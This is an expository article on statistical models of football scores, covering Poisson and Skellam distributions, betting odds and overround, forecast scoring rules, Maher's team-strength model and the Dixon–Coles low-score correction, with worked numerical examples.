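# Modelling football scores: Dixon–Coles, bivariate Poisson and later models, and how well they forecast

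## From scoring rates to match probabilities and betting odds

A football score model is a statistical model that assigns a probability to every possible final score of an association football match. Adding the probabilities of the relevant scores gives the chance of any outcome that depends only on the score, such as a home win or at least three goals. Bookmakers use these models to set odds, bettors use them to look for odds that are too generous, and researchers use them to simulate whole leagues and cups. Almost all of the models start by giving each team a scoring rate, which is its expected number of goals in that match, and assuming that the number it scores follows a Poisson distribution with that mean. The best-known refinement, the Dixon–Coles correction, starts the same way and then adjusts the probabilities of only four low scores.

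X and Y are the numbers of goals scored by the home and away teams, and λ and μ are their scoring rates. The example is a match with λ = 1.6 and μ = 1.1. These rates add up to 2.7 goals, close to the average of 2.69 that Shelopugin and Sirotkin (2026) report in *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide*.

### Goals as rare events

Cut the 90 minutes into many short slices. In any one slice a goal is very unlikely, and two goals are practically impossible, but there are a great many slices. Suppose there are n of them, each with a probability λ/n of a home goal, whatever happened in the others. The chance that the home team never scores is then (1 − λ/n)ⁿ. With 90 one-minute slices and λ = 1.6 that comes to 19.9%. As the slices shrink it settles at e^(−λ), which is 20.2%. The same limit, taken for one goal, two goals and so on, gives the Poisson distribution:

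$$P(X = x) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{x}}{x!}, \qquad x = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

The home team in the example therefore has a 20.2% chance of scoring no goals, 32.3% of scoring one, 25.8% of scoring two, 13.8% of scoring three, and 7.9% of scoring four or more.

If a team scores at a constant rate, its goals in a fixed period follow a Poisson distribution and the times between them follow an exponential distribution, as *Poisson Modeling and Predicting English Premier League Goal Scoring* (2021) sets out. A team with λ = 1.6 goals per match waits 56 minutes for a goal on average and has a 45% chance of not scoring by half-time.

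Real teams do not score at a constant rate. Heuer, Müller and Rubner's *Soccer* (2010) covers twenty seasons of the German Bundesliga, in which only 45% of the goals came before half-time. If the rate changes in a way fixed before kick-off, a team's total still follows a Poisson distribution, with λ equal to the rate accumulated over the whole match. The total would generally not be Poisson if one goal changed the chance of the next. Heuer and his colleagues looked for teams that score more because they have already scored, and found no sign of them. They compare a match to two teams throwing dice, where a six is a goal and each side's number of throws depends on its strength that season. A scoring rate of 1.6 then corresponds to nine or ten throws.

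The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean. A scoring rate of 1.6 therefore also fixes the spread of the goals (variance 1.6, standard deviation about 1.26), with no separate parameter to adjust. Statisticians call data overdispersed if their variance is above the mean and underdispersed if it is below.

Pooling the goals of every team in a league is a poor test of this property. The pool mixes strong teams with weak ones, and a mixture of Poisson distributions with different means always has more variance than a single Poisson distribution with the same mean. The pooled goals are therefore overdispersed even if the Poisson assumption holds for each match. Heuer and colleagues instead estimated each team's strength from its other 33 matches of the season, gave every match its own pair of expected values, and added up the resulting Poisson distributions. The sum matched the real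 frequencies up to eight goals, while using one curve for all home teams and another for all away teams did not.

Their work also shows roughly how much of football is luck. Differences between teams, home advantage aside, contribute about 0.44 to the variance of a match's goal difference, while Poisson chance contributes about 3, which no model of team strength can reduce.

### The score matrix

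The independent Poisson model adds one more assumption, that neither team's goals affect the other's. The probability of a score is then the product of two Poisson probabilities:

$$P(X = x,\, Y = y) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{x}}{x!}\cdot\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^{y}}{y!}$$

For 1–1 in the example, that is 0.3230 × 0.3662 = 0.1183. Doing this for every pair of numbers fills the score matrix, here in percent, with home goals down the side and away goals along the top:

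| Home \ Away | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 6.72 | 7.39 | 4.07 | 1.49 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| **1** | 10.75 | 11.83 | 6.51 | 2.39 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| **2** | 8.60 | 9.46 | 5.20 | 1.91 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| **3** | 4.59 | 5.05 | 2.78 | 1.02 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| **4** | 1.84 | 2.02 | 1.11 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| **5+** | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Draws lie on the diagonal, home wins below it and away wins above it. The sums are 48.96% for a home win, 24.89% for a draw and 26.15% for an away win.

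The matrix is infinite in principle, so any calculation has to cut it off at some number of goals. Stopping at five goals each loses 0.7% of the probability here, which is enough to matter. Shelopugin and Sirotkin go up to 14 goals for each team, then divide every cell by the total so that the matrix sums to one. *Domain-Driven Identification of Football Probabilities* (2025) goes up to 50 because one team in its 359,035 matches scored about 30.

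These percentages resemble real ones. In the 2024/25 Europa League, home teams averaged 1.64 goals and away teams 1.19, and *Predicting Qualification Thresholds in the UEFA Champions League and Europa League* (Winkelmann, Michels and Deutscher, 2026) reports 48.6% home wins, 24.3% draws and 27.1% away wins. The closeness is partly luck, because the league phase has only 144 matches and the share of draws therefore has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. A year later, home teams averaged 1.52 goals and away teams 1.16, and only 17.4% of the matches were draws.

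The probability of a draw depends on the teams' scoring rates as well as the gap between them. For two equal teams with a scoring rate of 1.1 each, Shelopugin and Sirotkin calculate a 29.1% chance of a draw. If both rates rise to 1.6, the chance falls to 23.4%, because more goals create more ways for the teams' scores to differ.

The three results form the match result market, which bookmakers write as 1X2, but the matrix can price any bet on the final score. *Domain-Driven Identification of Football Probabilities* treats each bet as a set of winning scores, so its probability is the sum of the matching cells. "Under 2.5 goals" wins in six cells, 0–0, 1–0, 0–1, 1–1, 2–0 and 0–2, which add up to 49.36%. "Over 2.5" takes the remaining 50.64%, since the half goal means the total can never equal the line. "Both teams to score" wins in every cell outside the first row and first column, and these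 add up to 53.24%.

Over/under bets are simpler to price because the sum of two independent Poisson variables is itself Poisson. In the example, total goals follow a Poisson distribution with mean 2.7. *Soccer* (2022), a paper on team resilience that shares its short title with the Münster one, plots the total goals of 17,879 Bundesliga matches from 1963 onwards against a Poisson curve with mean 3.1. It also uses the fact that, if the two teams' scores are independent, each goal in a match with a known total belongs to the home team with probability λ/(λ + μ), independently of the other goals. In the example this probability is 0.593, so a match known only to have had two goals has a 48% probability of having ended 1–1.

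The probability of an exact score is a single cell of the matrix. The most likely score is 1–1, at 11.83%, followed by 1–0 at 10.75% and 2–1 at 9.46%. A draw is nevertheless the least likely of the three results. Home wins are spread over many cells, each smaller than 1–1, but their total probability is higher than that of the draws on the diagonal. Liang (2026), in *From Score Matrices to Football-Aware Match-State Simulation*, used the same matrices from one score model to predict the results of 150 Premier League matches in two ways. Summing the cells for each result and picking the most likely result was right 80 times, while taking the result from the most likely score was right 48 times.

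### The goal difference

Sometimes only the margin matters. The difference X − Y between two independent Poisson variables follows the Skellam distribution:

$$P(X - Y = k) = e^{-(\lambda+\mu)}\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\right)^{k/2} I_{|k|}\!\left(2\sqrt{\lambda\mu}\right)$$

Here I is the modified Bessel function of the first kind, a forbidding name for what is in this case a sum along one diagonal of the matrix. Set k = 0 and write the function out as a series, and the formula becomes

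$$P(X = Y) = e^{-(\lambda+\mu)}\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\frac{(\lambda\mu)^{n}}{(n!)^{2}}$$

whose terms are the probabilities of 0–0, 1–1, 2–2 and onwards: 6.72 + 11.83 + 5.20 + 1.02 + 0.11 + 0.01, or 24.89% again.

The mean of the Skellam distribution is λ − μ and its variance is λ + μ. The home team in the example is half a goal better on average, with a standard deviation of 1.64 goals, which is why the weaker side still wins more than one match in four. The distribution also gives the probabilities for handicap bets. The home team wins by exactly one goal 23.4% of the time and by two or more, which "home team −1.5" requires, 25.5% of the time. Over/under bets and exact scores require the matrix, because the Skellam distribution does not distinguish 1–0 from 4–3.

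### Odds and the overround

Decimal odds of D mean that a winning bet of one unit returns D, stake included. If the bet wins with probability p, its expected return is pD, and the odds are fair when pD = 1, or D = 1/p. In the example, the fair odds are 2.04 for the home win, 4.02 for the draw, 3.82 for the away win and 8.45 for a score of 1–1.

Bookmakers do not offer fair odds. Whelan (2026), in *Basics of Betting Markets*, writes the odds they do offer as D = (1 − m)/p, where m is the share of each stake that the bookmaker expects to keep. He works through Paddy Power's odds for Tottenham against Aston Villa on 10 January 2026, which were 13/8, 12/5 and 6/4 in the British fractional style. Fractional odds leave out the returned stake, so adding one turns them into decimal odds:

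| Result | Decimal odds | 1 / odds | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tottenham win | 2.625 | 0.381 | 0.354 |
| Draw | 3.400 | 0.294 | 0.274 |
| Aston Villa win | 2.500 | 0.400 | 0.372 |
| Sum | | 1.075 | 1.000 |

If the odds were fair, their inverses would be probabilities and would add up to 1. They add up to 1.075, and the excess, 0.075 or 7.5%, is the overround, though Whelan uses that name for the whole sum. The bookmaker's margin is a slightly different quantity, m = 1 − 1/1.075, or 7.0%.

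Simple normalisation removes the overround by dividing each inverse by the sum of them all:

$$p_i = \frac{1/D_i}{\sum_j 1/D_j}$$

That gives the last column of the table. Villa, slight favourites at 37.2%, won 2–1.

Simple normalisation assumes that the bookmaker takes the same margin on every outcome, but there is plenty of evidence against this. Many betting markets show a favourite–longshot bias, in which bets on outsiders lose more on average than bets on favourites. Whelan warns that where this bias exists, normalised probabilities are too high for the outsider and too low for the favourite. More elaborate methods try to correct for it, and *Domain-Driven Identification of Football Probabilities* lists eleven ways of converting odds to probabilities before adding its own. Simple normalisation is still the common starting point. The timing of the odds also matters, because prices reflect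 more information as the match approaches. This is why closing odds, the last ones offered before kick-off, are of special interest.

The same arithmetic can be used to check whether a model's probability justifies a bet. If a bookmaker used the example's probabilities and added a 7% margin, the odds would be 1.90, 3.74 and 3.56. A bet on the home win at 1.90 breaks even if it wins 1/1.90 of the time, or 52.6%. A bettor whose model puts the home win at 50% thinks the bookmaker's probability is slightly too low, but would still expect to lose money on the bet. A model can therefore be a little better than the bookmaker's and earn nothing. If the bettor's model puts the home win at 55%, the expected return is 0.55 × 1.90 = 1.045, a profit of 4.5% if the model is right.

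### Scoring a forecast

We have to judge a model's probabilities against match results, which are single events rather than probabilities. Scoring rules do this by giving each forecast a penalty once the match is over. Three rules dominate work on football. Let a forecast be (p_H, p_D, p_A) for home win, draw and away win, and let o be 1 for the result that occurred and 0 for the other two.

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual result:

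$$\text{Log loss} = -\ln p_{\text{result}}$$

The Brier score adds up the squared errors over all three results:

$$\text{Brier} = (p_H - o_H)^2 + (p_D - o_D)^2 + (p_A - o_A)^2$$

The ranked probability score, or RPS, puts the results in order, home win, draw, away win, and compares running totals:

$$\text{RPS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_H - o_H)^2 + (p_H + p_D - o_H - o_D)^2\right]$$

For each of them lower is better, and the figure that a paper reports is the average over many matches.

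Take the example's forecast, (0.4896, 0.2489, 0.2615), and suppose the home team wins. Log loss is −ln 0.4896 = 0.714. The Brier score is 0.5104² + 0.2489² + 0.2615² = 0.391. For the RPS the running totals of the forecast are 0.4896 and 0.7385, those of the result are 1 and 1, and the score is half of 0.5104² + 0.2615², or 0.164. The other results give:

| If the match ends in | Log loss | Brier score | RPS |
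|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.714 | 0.391 | 0.164 |
| Draw | 1.391 | 0.872 | 0.154 |
| Away win | 1.341 | 0.847 | 0.393 |
| Average, if the forecast is exactly right | 1.047 | 0.630 | 0.222 |

In the RPS column, the forecast scores best when the match is drawn, even though it gave a home win twice the probability of a draw. This is because the RPS treats the outcomes as ordered. A draw lies between the two wins, so it is never very far from a forecast with probability on both sides. Constantinou and Fenton, in *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules*, argue that this is correct because, with the home team leading by one, a single away goal makes it a draw, and an away win takes two. In one of their test cases, the home team wins, and the two forecasts for home win, draw and away win are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Both have a Brier score of 0.26 and the same log loss.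 The RPS is 0.085 for the first and 0.125 for the second, because the second gives more probability to an away win, the outcome furthest from a home win.

All three scores are proper, so in the long run no forecast beats the true probabilities. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, considers a home team that truly wins nine times in ten and otherwise draws. In most single matches, a forecaster who declares the home win certain scores better than one who gives the true probabilities. Over many matches, the true probabilities have the better average Brier score, 0.18 against 0.20. Log loss is far harsher, giving the certain forecaster an infinite penalty at the first draw. Researchers disagree about which score to prefer, and many report more than one. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) gives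 RPS and log loss, and *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation* (2026) gives all three.

A forecast that gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third has a log loss of 1.099 and a Brier score of 0.667, whatever the results. Liang's statistical model averaged 0.988 and 0.587 over 150 Premier League matches, with an RPS of 0.209. So a competent model improves on the one-third forecast by only about 0.11 in log loss, and two competent models will differ by far less. Even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would not score near zero, as the bottom row of the table shows.

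Papers calculate log loss in different ways. Wheatcroft uses base-2 logarithms and calls the result the ignorance score, so the 0.714 above becomes 1.030. Shelopugin and Sirotkin average three separate yes-or-no losses, one for each result, which turns the same 0.714 into 0.435 and lowers their typical averages to about 0.58. Both methods are valid, but their figures can't be compared directly with each other or with the log loss above.

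The example took λ and μ as given, but a forecaster has to estimate them from past matches, usually by maximum likelihood. This means choosing the parameter values that make the observed scores most probable. The logarithm of that probability is a sum over matches, so this is equivalent to minimising log loss on the past scores.

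## 1950s to 1982: from counting goals to measuring teams

The first statisticians who studied football scores pooled the goals of many teams and looked for a single distribution to fit them, instead of estimating a scoring rate for each team. M. J. Moroney did this in *Facts from Figures*, a popular introduction to statistics (third edition, 1956), and found that the Poisson and the negative binomial both described the goals adequately.

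The negative binomial is a distribution for counts with one more parameter than the Poisson. *Extending the Dixon and Coles model* (Michels, Ötting and Karlis, 2023) gives its variance as m + m²/φ, where m is the mean. The variance is therefore always above the mean, and the gap shrinks as φ grows. Pooled goals are overdispersed, so the extra parameter helps the distribution fit them.

### Reep, Benjamin and the case for chance

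Charles Reep began recording football matches in 1950, using his own shorthand for every action on the ball. In 1968 he and the statistician Bernard Benjamin published *Skill and Chance in Association Football*, which was mainly about passing. They counted how many passes a team completed before each move ended, and found that the counts closely followed a negative binomial distribution. Three years later, with Richard Pollard as a third author, they reported that goals also followed this distribution.

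They took this as evidence of chance. Pollard (2019) explains in *Invalid Interpretation of Passing Sequence Data to Assess Team Performance in Football* that the distribution assumes events occur at random within a fixed framework of probability, so a good fit implied that chance played a large part in both passing and scoring. The 1968 paper drew the stronger conclusion that "chance does dominate the game" (quoted by Lyons). Reep nevertheless thought tactics had some use, and he spent the 1950s advising Wolverhampton Wanderers and other clubs on a very direct style of play.

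The trouble with this argument is that differences in skill also produce a negative binomial. If each team's goals are Poisson but the scoring rate Λ varies from one team to another, the variance of the pooled goals is

$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = E(\Lambda) + \operatorname{Var}(\Lambda)$$

The second term, the spread of the scoring rates, is what makes the pool overdispersed. Take a league in which half the teams score at a rate of 1 and the other half at a rate of 2. The pooled mean is 1.5 and the pooled variance is 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. The table compares the pooled goals with a Poisson distribution and a negative binomial of the same mean, in percent:

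| Goals | Pooled teams | Poisson, mean 1.5 | Negative binomial, mean 1.5, φ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.2 | 22.3 | 25.0 |
| 1 | 31.9 | 33.5 | 32.1 |
| 2 | 22.7 | 25.1 | 22.9 |
| 3 | 12.1 | 12.6 | 12.0 |
| 4+ | 8.1 | 6.6 | 8.0 |

The pooled scores contain more zeros and more high scores than a Poisson distribution would give, because weak teams add extra zeros and strong teams add extra high scores. The negative binomial fits the pooled scores almost perfectly, even though no individual team's goals in this league follow that distribution. The fit would be exact if the teams' scoring rates followed a gamma distribution instead of taking just two values.

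A team's goal total also follows a negative binomial distribution if each goal raises its chance of scoring again by a fixed amount, even when all teams are equally good. Reep, Pollard and Benjamin leaned towards something like this in 1971, when they wrote that the chance of a goal changes during a match and depends on prior scoring. Pooled goal totals can't distinguish this explanation from the first. Doing so requires a comparison that allows for team strength, and the one Heuer and his colleagues made for the Bundesliga counted against this second explanation.

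A small version of the same check appeared in *The Mathematical Gazette* in the early 1980s. Ian Anderson, who taught the Poisson distribution at the University of Glasgow, wrote in with Scotland's goals against England, one team against one opponent. Over 97 matches Scotland had failed to score 18 times, scored once 32 times and scored twice 27 times, and the Poisson distribution predicts 18, 31 and 25. The variance of Scotland's goals comes to 1.9 against a mean of 1.7, a gap well within what chance would produce in 97 matches. (England's record fitted less well, with too many ones and too few threes.)

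### Hill's league tables

Hill (1974), in *Association Football and Statistical Inference*, went at the question from the other end. If football were pure chance, nobody could predict a league table. Before the 1971–72 season a panel of journalists at the magazine *Goal* had forecast the finishing order of six British leagues, and Hill compared their forecasts with the final tables. Hinkley (1975) reprints the data in *Comparison of Predicted and Realized Rankings*, and they give these rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect forecast and random guessing averages 0:

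| League | Teams | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| English Division 1 | 22 | 0.73 |
| English Division 2 | 22 | 0.50 |
| English Division 3 | 24 | 0.64 |
| English Division 4 | 24 | 0.18 |
| Scottish Division 1 | 18 | 0.73 |
| Scottish Division 2 | 19 | 0.54 |

In leagues of this size, random guessing would give correlations with a standard deviation between 0.21 and 0.24. Five of the six correlations are more than twice that, and only the English Fourth Division looks unpredictable.

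The forecasts were still far from precise. The journalists' pick to win the English First Division came sixth, and they had placed the eventual champions ninth. Hinkley tested where their success came from and concluded that most of it lay in separating the better half of each league from the worse half, though they also had a small but consistent ability to order the teams within each half.

Hill did not claim that his finding was surprising. Lyons quotes him as writing, "That both skill and chance are involved seems too obvious". The paper equally challenged statisticians who disapproved of significance tests to say how they would have handled the same data, and Hinkley's paper was one of the replies.

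Reep's claim about matches and Hill's about seasons are compatible, as the variance figures from the Bundesliga show. In one match, differences between teams account for only about 13% of the variance in goal difference. Over a season of 34 matches, a team's advantage grows in proportion to the number of matches, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. By the end of the season, differences between teams account for roughly 70% of the variance in goal difference. But a rank correlation gives no probability for any single match, and it can't show whether a team finished high by scoring a lot or by conceding little.

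### Maher's model

Maher (1982), in *Modelling association football scores*, went back to the Poisson distribution that earlier authors had rejected, and gave each team its own parameters. Suppose team i plays at home to team j. In the form that later work took over, the scoring rates are

$$\lambda = \gamma\,\alpha_i\,\beta_j, \qquad \mu = \alpha_j\,\beta_i$$

Here α is a team's attack strength and β describes its defence. Since β multiplies the opponent's scoring rate, a good defence has a low β. Home advantage, γ, multiplies the home team's rate and is the same for every team. Given these rates, the two teams' goals are independent Poisson variables.

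Most later papers take logarithms, which turns the products into sums. Boshnakov, Kharrat and McHale (2016), in *A Bivariate Weibull Count Model for Forecasting Association Football Scores*, write the home team's rate as log λ = αᵢ + βⱼ + γ, where each symbol on the right-hand side is the logarithm of the one above. They estimated γ as 0.295 for the Premier League, which multiplies the home team's rate by about 1.34.

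Without one added constraint, the model has no unique solution, because doubling every α and halving every β leaves all the scoring rates unchanged. Maher required the attack parameters to have the same sum as the defence parameters, while others set the average attack parameter to 1. The choice doesn't affect any forecast.

### Estimating the strengths

Write xᵢⱼ for the goals that team i scores at home to team j, and yᵢⱼ for the goals that j scores in the same match. Leaving out terms that do not involve the parameters, the log-likelihood of a season is

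$$\ln L = \sum_{i \neq j}\Big[x_{ij}\ln(\gamma\alpha_i\beta_j) - \gamma\alpha_i\beta_j + y_{ij}\ln(\alpha_j\beta_i) - \alpha_j\beta_i\Big]$$

Setting its derivatives to zero gives one equation for each parameter. If every team plays every other once at home and once away, these are

$$\alpha_i = \frac{S_i}{(1+\gamma)\sum_{j\neq i}\beta_j}, \qquad \beta_i = \frac{C_i}{(1+\gamma)\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_j}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\text{all home goals}}{\text{all away goals}}$$

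where Sᵢ is the number of goals the team scored over the season and Cᵢ the number it conceded. Each equation makes an expected total equal to the real one. A team that scored 60 goals gets the attack strength at which the model expects it to score 60 against those opponents.

The equations for the attack parameters contain the defence parameters, and vice versa, so there is no direct formula for either. The simplest method is to guess the defence parameters, calculate the attack parameters from them, recalculate the defence parameters from those, and repeat until the estimates stop changing.

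Take a league of three teams, A, B and C, with the home team down the side:

| Home \ Away | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 3–1 | 2–0 |
| **B** | 1–1 | – | 2–1 |
| **C** | 1–2 | 1–1 | – |

Home teams scored 10 goals and away teams 6, so γ = 1.667 straight away. Team A scored 8 and conceded 3, B scored 5 and conceded 6, and C scored 3 and conceded 7. Start with every β equal to 1. The first attack strength is then 8/(2.667 × 2) = 1.5 for A, and the rest follow:

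| | α of A | α of B | α of C | β of A | β of B | β of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1.500 | 0.938 | 0.563 | 0.750 | 1.091 | 1.077 |
| Round 2 | 1.384 | 1.026 | 0.611 | 0.687 | 1.128 | 1.089 |
| Round 5 | 1.343 | 1.067 | 0.621 | 0.666 | 1.146 | 1.089 |
| Final, rescaled | 1.313 | 1.045 | 0.607 | 0.681 | 1.172 | 1.113 |

The last row uses the constraint that both sets have the same sum. When A plays B at home, A's scoring rate is 1.667 × 1.313 × 1.172 = 2.56 and B's is 1.045 × 0.681 = 0.71. These two rates are enough to calculate the score matrix. A's expected goals over its four matches add up to 2.56 + 2.44 + 1.54 + 1.46 = 8.00, the number it actually scored.

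The model rates C's defence as slightly better than B's, even though C conceded more goals, because its equations account for the strength of the attacks each team faced. Both played A, but C also faced B's attack, rated 1.045, while B faced C's, rated only 0.607.

A cruder method, used in the mathematics magazine Plus, divides each team's goals by the league average, without iteration. Arsenal had scored 64 goals after 37 matches of the 2008/09 Premier League, when the average was 46, so their attack strength was 1.39. In a completed season of 20 teams, this method comes close to the full solution because any two teams have played almost the same opponents. It is less reliable in October, when one team may have played all of the top four and another none of them.

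### How many parameters, and how good a fit

The most general version of the model gave each team four parameters, with separate attack and defence values for home and away matches. Maher arranged this and simpler versions in a hierarchy and compared them on results from the four English divisions over three seasons of the 1970s. Such comparisons usually use a likelihood ratio test. Extra parameters always raise the maximum log-likelihood a little, even if they describe nothing real, so the test checks whether the rise is larger than useless parameters would produce.

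In a division of 22 teams, the general version has 86 free parameters. The version with one attack and one defence parameter per team and a shared home advantage has 44. At the usual 5% level, the 42 extra parameters are justified only if they raise the log-likelihood by at least about 29. Maher's tests favoured the smaller model. Teams differed in both attack and defence, so neither could be dropped, but there was no good case for giving each team its own home advantage. The smaller model fits 924 goal counts, two from each of 462 matches, with its 44 parameters.

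Maher then compared how often each score occurred with its expected frequency under the independent Poisson model. The model was reasonably accurate, with small systematic differences. Once each team had its own scoring rate, the negative binomial was no longer necessary, as the mixture argument implies if unequal strength was the main source of the overdispersion.

Real matches still ended in draws more often than the model predicted, which was its clearest remaining fault. The assumption of independence was an obvious possible cause, because a model can have the right distribution for each team's goals and still give the wrong probabilities for combinations of the two. Maher therefore tried a bivariate Poisson model, in which both teams' totals include a shared random component. This was the first use of such a model for football scores, and he found that a correlation of about 0.2 between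 the teams' goals improved the fit. In the running example, with λ = 1.6 and μ = 1.1, a correlation of that size raises the probability of a draw from 24.9% to 28.2% without changing either team's expected goals.

All of this described finished seasons. Maher did not forecast matches the model had not seen or compare its probabilities with a bookmaker's, so the good fit did not show whether the model could predict results. Each team's attack and defence also stayed fixed from August to May. A club that sold its best striker at Christmas kept the same α for the whole season, and the likelihood gave equal weight to matches from the opening and final weekends.

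## 1997: the Dixon and Coles model

Statisticians at Lancaster University took up Maher's model in the 1990s with a practical aim, which was to win money from bookmakers. Kucharski (2016), in *How science and statistics are taking over sport*, traces the work to an exercise in which undergraduates analysed the goals in an imaginary football match. Mark Dixon, a researcher in the department, found the method simplistic but promising, and he developed it with his colleague Stuart Coles. (His day job was working out how high Britain's sea walls needed to be.)

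Dixon and Coles (1997), in *Modelling association football scores and inefficiencies in the football betting market*, fitted their model to English league and cup matches from 1992 to 1995. They then tested it against bookmakers' fixed odds from 1995/96. With fixed odds, a bettor knows the payout when placing the bet.

Dixon and Coles wanted a model that allowed for home advantage and the quality of both teams, separated attack from defence, took account of the opponents a team had faced, and rated teams mainly on their recent results (Foulds, *A Study of Home Advantage in Football*, 2016). Maher's model already did all of this except favour recent results. Dixon and Coles kept its scoring rates, λ = γαᵢβⱼ and μ = αⱼβᵢ, and added ρ, which adjusts the probabilities of four low scores, and ξ, which controls how quickly old results lose their influence.

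### Four scores that did not fit

If the two teams' goals are independent, the frequency of a score is the frequency of its home goals multiplied by the frequency of its away goals. For example, if home teams fail to score in 25% of matches and away teams in 35%, then 8.75% of matches should end 0–0. Dixon and Coles compared these expected frequencies with the actual ones for every common score. According to Lazarou's *Dixon and Coles Negative Binomial Model for Football* (2025), they found independence a sensible assumption except at 0–0, 1–0, 0–1 and 1–1.

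The independent model gave too little probability to 0–0 and 1–1 draws and too much to 1–0 and 0–1 wins. Lazarou says the opposite, but Winkelmann and colleagues describe the correction as moving probability from those wins to those draws. This is also consistent with Maher's model, which predicted too few draws.

Petretta, Schiavon and Diquigiovanni (2021), in *On the dependence in football match outcomes*, repeated the comparison on 9,130 matches from the five biggest European leagues, played between 2014 and 2019. A figure of 100 would mean that a score occurred exactly as often as independence predicts:

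| Score | Observed frequency as % of expected | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 99.5 | 2.3 |
| 1–0 | 94.5 | 1.8 |
| 0–1 | 93.0 | 2.0 |
| 1–1 | 102.1 | 1.7 |

In these newer matches, each of the narrow wins is rarer than expected by more than three standard errors, but neither draw is significantly more common than expected.

Pooling makes these ratios hard to interpret, though, as it did for Reep's goal counts. Some matches pair a strong home team with a weak visitor and others the reverse, so a high λ tends to go with a low μ. Even if goals are independent within every match, one-sided scores are then more common than the product of the two frequencies would imply, and 0–0 is less common. This effect seems to explain the rest of the 2014–19 figures, in which 0–4 was 40% more common than expected and 4–4 was 47% less common. Goalless draws between any two given teams may therefore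 be more common than independence would imply, even though the pooled ratio for 0–0 is 99.5. Petretta and colleagues urge caution for the same reason, and point out that this can't be checked directly because a team plays at home to each opponent only once a season.

### The correction

The way around this is to estimate the departure from independence together with the teams' strengths. Dixon and Coles multiplied the independent Poisson probability of each score by a factor τ:

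$$P(X = x,\, Y = y) = \tau(x, y)\,\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{x}}{x!}\cdot\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^{y}}{y!}$$

$$\tau(1,1) = 1 - \rho, \qquad \tau(0,0) = 1 - \lambda\mu\rho, \qquad \tau(1,0) = 1 + \mu\rho, \qquad \tau(0,1) = 1 + \lambda\rho$$

For every other score, τ is 1. When ρ = 0, the four factors are also 1 and the model reduces to the independent one. A negative ρ makes 0–0 and 1–1 more likely and 1–0 and 0–1 less likely.

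The factors look arbitrary until one multiplies them out. Write δ for λμρe^(−λ−μ). The table gives the change in each cell, and then the probabilities in the running example (λ = 1.6, μ = 1.1) with ρ = −0.1:

| Score | Independent probability | τ − 1 | Change | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | e^(−λ−μ) | −λμρ | −δ | 6.72 | 7.90 |
| 0–1 | μe^(−λ−μ) | +λρ | +δ | 7.39 | 6.21 |
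| 1–0 | λe^(−λ−μ) | +μρ | +δ | 10.75 | 9.57 |
| 1–1 | λμe^(−λ−μ) | −ρ | −δ | 11.83 | 13.01 |

All four changes are the same size, here 1.18 percentage points. Two are positive and two are negative, so they cancel and the probabilities in the matrix still sum to one.

The changes also cancel along every row and column. The probability that the home team fails to score is the sum of the top row of the matrix, in which 0–0 gains exactly what 0–1 loses. In the row for one home goal, the changes to 1–0 and 1–1 cancel too, and no other row changes. The columns work the same way. Dixon and Coles could therefore change how often teams drew while each team's goals still followed a Poisson distribution with the same mean.

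τ can be written more compactly using a function q, with q(0) = λ, q(1) = −1 and q = 0 for all higher scores, and a function r that is the same but with μ in place of λ. Then τ(x, y) = 1 − ρ·q(x)·r(y). The average of q over a Poisson distribution with mean λ is λe^(−λ) − λe^(−λ) = 0, and this zero average keeps the totals unchanged. Michels and colleagues identify this as a special case of the Sarmanov family, a large family of distributions in which other choices of q would move probability between other scores.

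In the example, the probability of a draw rises from 24.9% to 27.3%, while a home win falls from 49.0% to 47.8% and an away win from 26.2% to 25.0%. The fair odds on the draw shorten from 4.02 to 3.67. The correlation between the two teams' goals is only 0.009, whereas Maher's model required a correlation of about 0.2 to raise the probability of the same draw to 28.2%. Maher's shared component changes probabilities across the whole matrix, while the correction only moves probability from one-goal wins to draws.

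The adjustment affects other bets differently. The probability of "both teams to score" rises by 1.18 percentage points because 1–1 becomes more likely, while that of "under 1.5 goals" falls by 1.18 points. All four adjusted scores have fewer than 2.5 goals, so the probability of "under 2.5" stays at 49.36% whatever the value of ρ. A handicap bet that needs the home team to win by two is also unaffected. Petretta and colleagues count this as a fault, because the model was adjusted for 1X2 betting and its dependence parameter has no effect on the most popular goal line.

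### How large ρ can be, and how well anyone can measure it

No probability may be negative, so none of the four factors may fall below zero. This limits ρ:

$$\max\!\left(-\frac{1}{\lambda},\, -\frac{1}{\mu}\right) \le \rho \le \min\!\left(\frac{1}{\lambda\mu},\, 1\right)$$

In the example, ρ can range from −0.625 to 0.568. At the lower end, the probability of 0–1 reaches zero. All matches share one ρ, so it has to be valid for every match, and the most lopsided or high-scoring match sets the limit. A home team with a scoring rate of 4 would rule out anything below −0.25. Real estimates stay well inside these limits. Shelopugin and Sirotkin, who still used the correction in 2026, searched in steps of 0.001 and settled on −0.060, which would move each cell in the example by 0.71 percentage points. They rescale the matrix after applying τ. The four changes cancel, so the rescaling only makes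 up for the very high scores they leave out.

Only matches that end in one of the four scores give direct information about ρ, and in the example these are 37% of all matches. If every match had the example's scoring rates, and those rates were known exactly, the standard error of ρ after n matches would be about 1.24/√n, or 0.064 for a Premier League season of 380 matches. A true value of −0.06 could not then be reliably distinguished from zero. If an analyst refitted ρ every summer on one season of one league, the changes in the estimate would be mostly noise.

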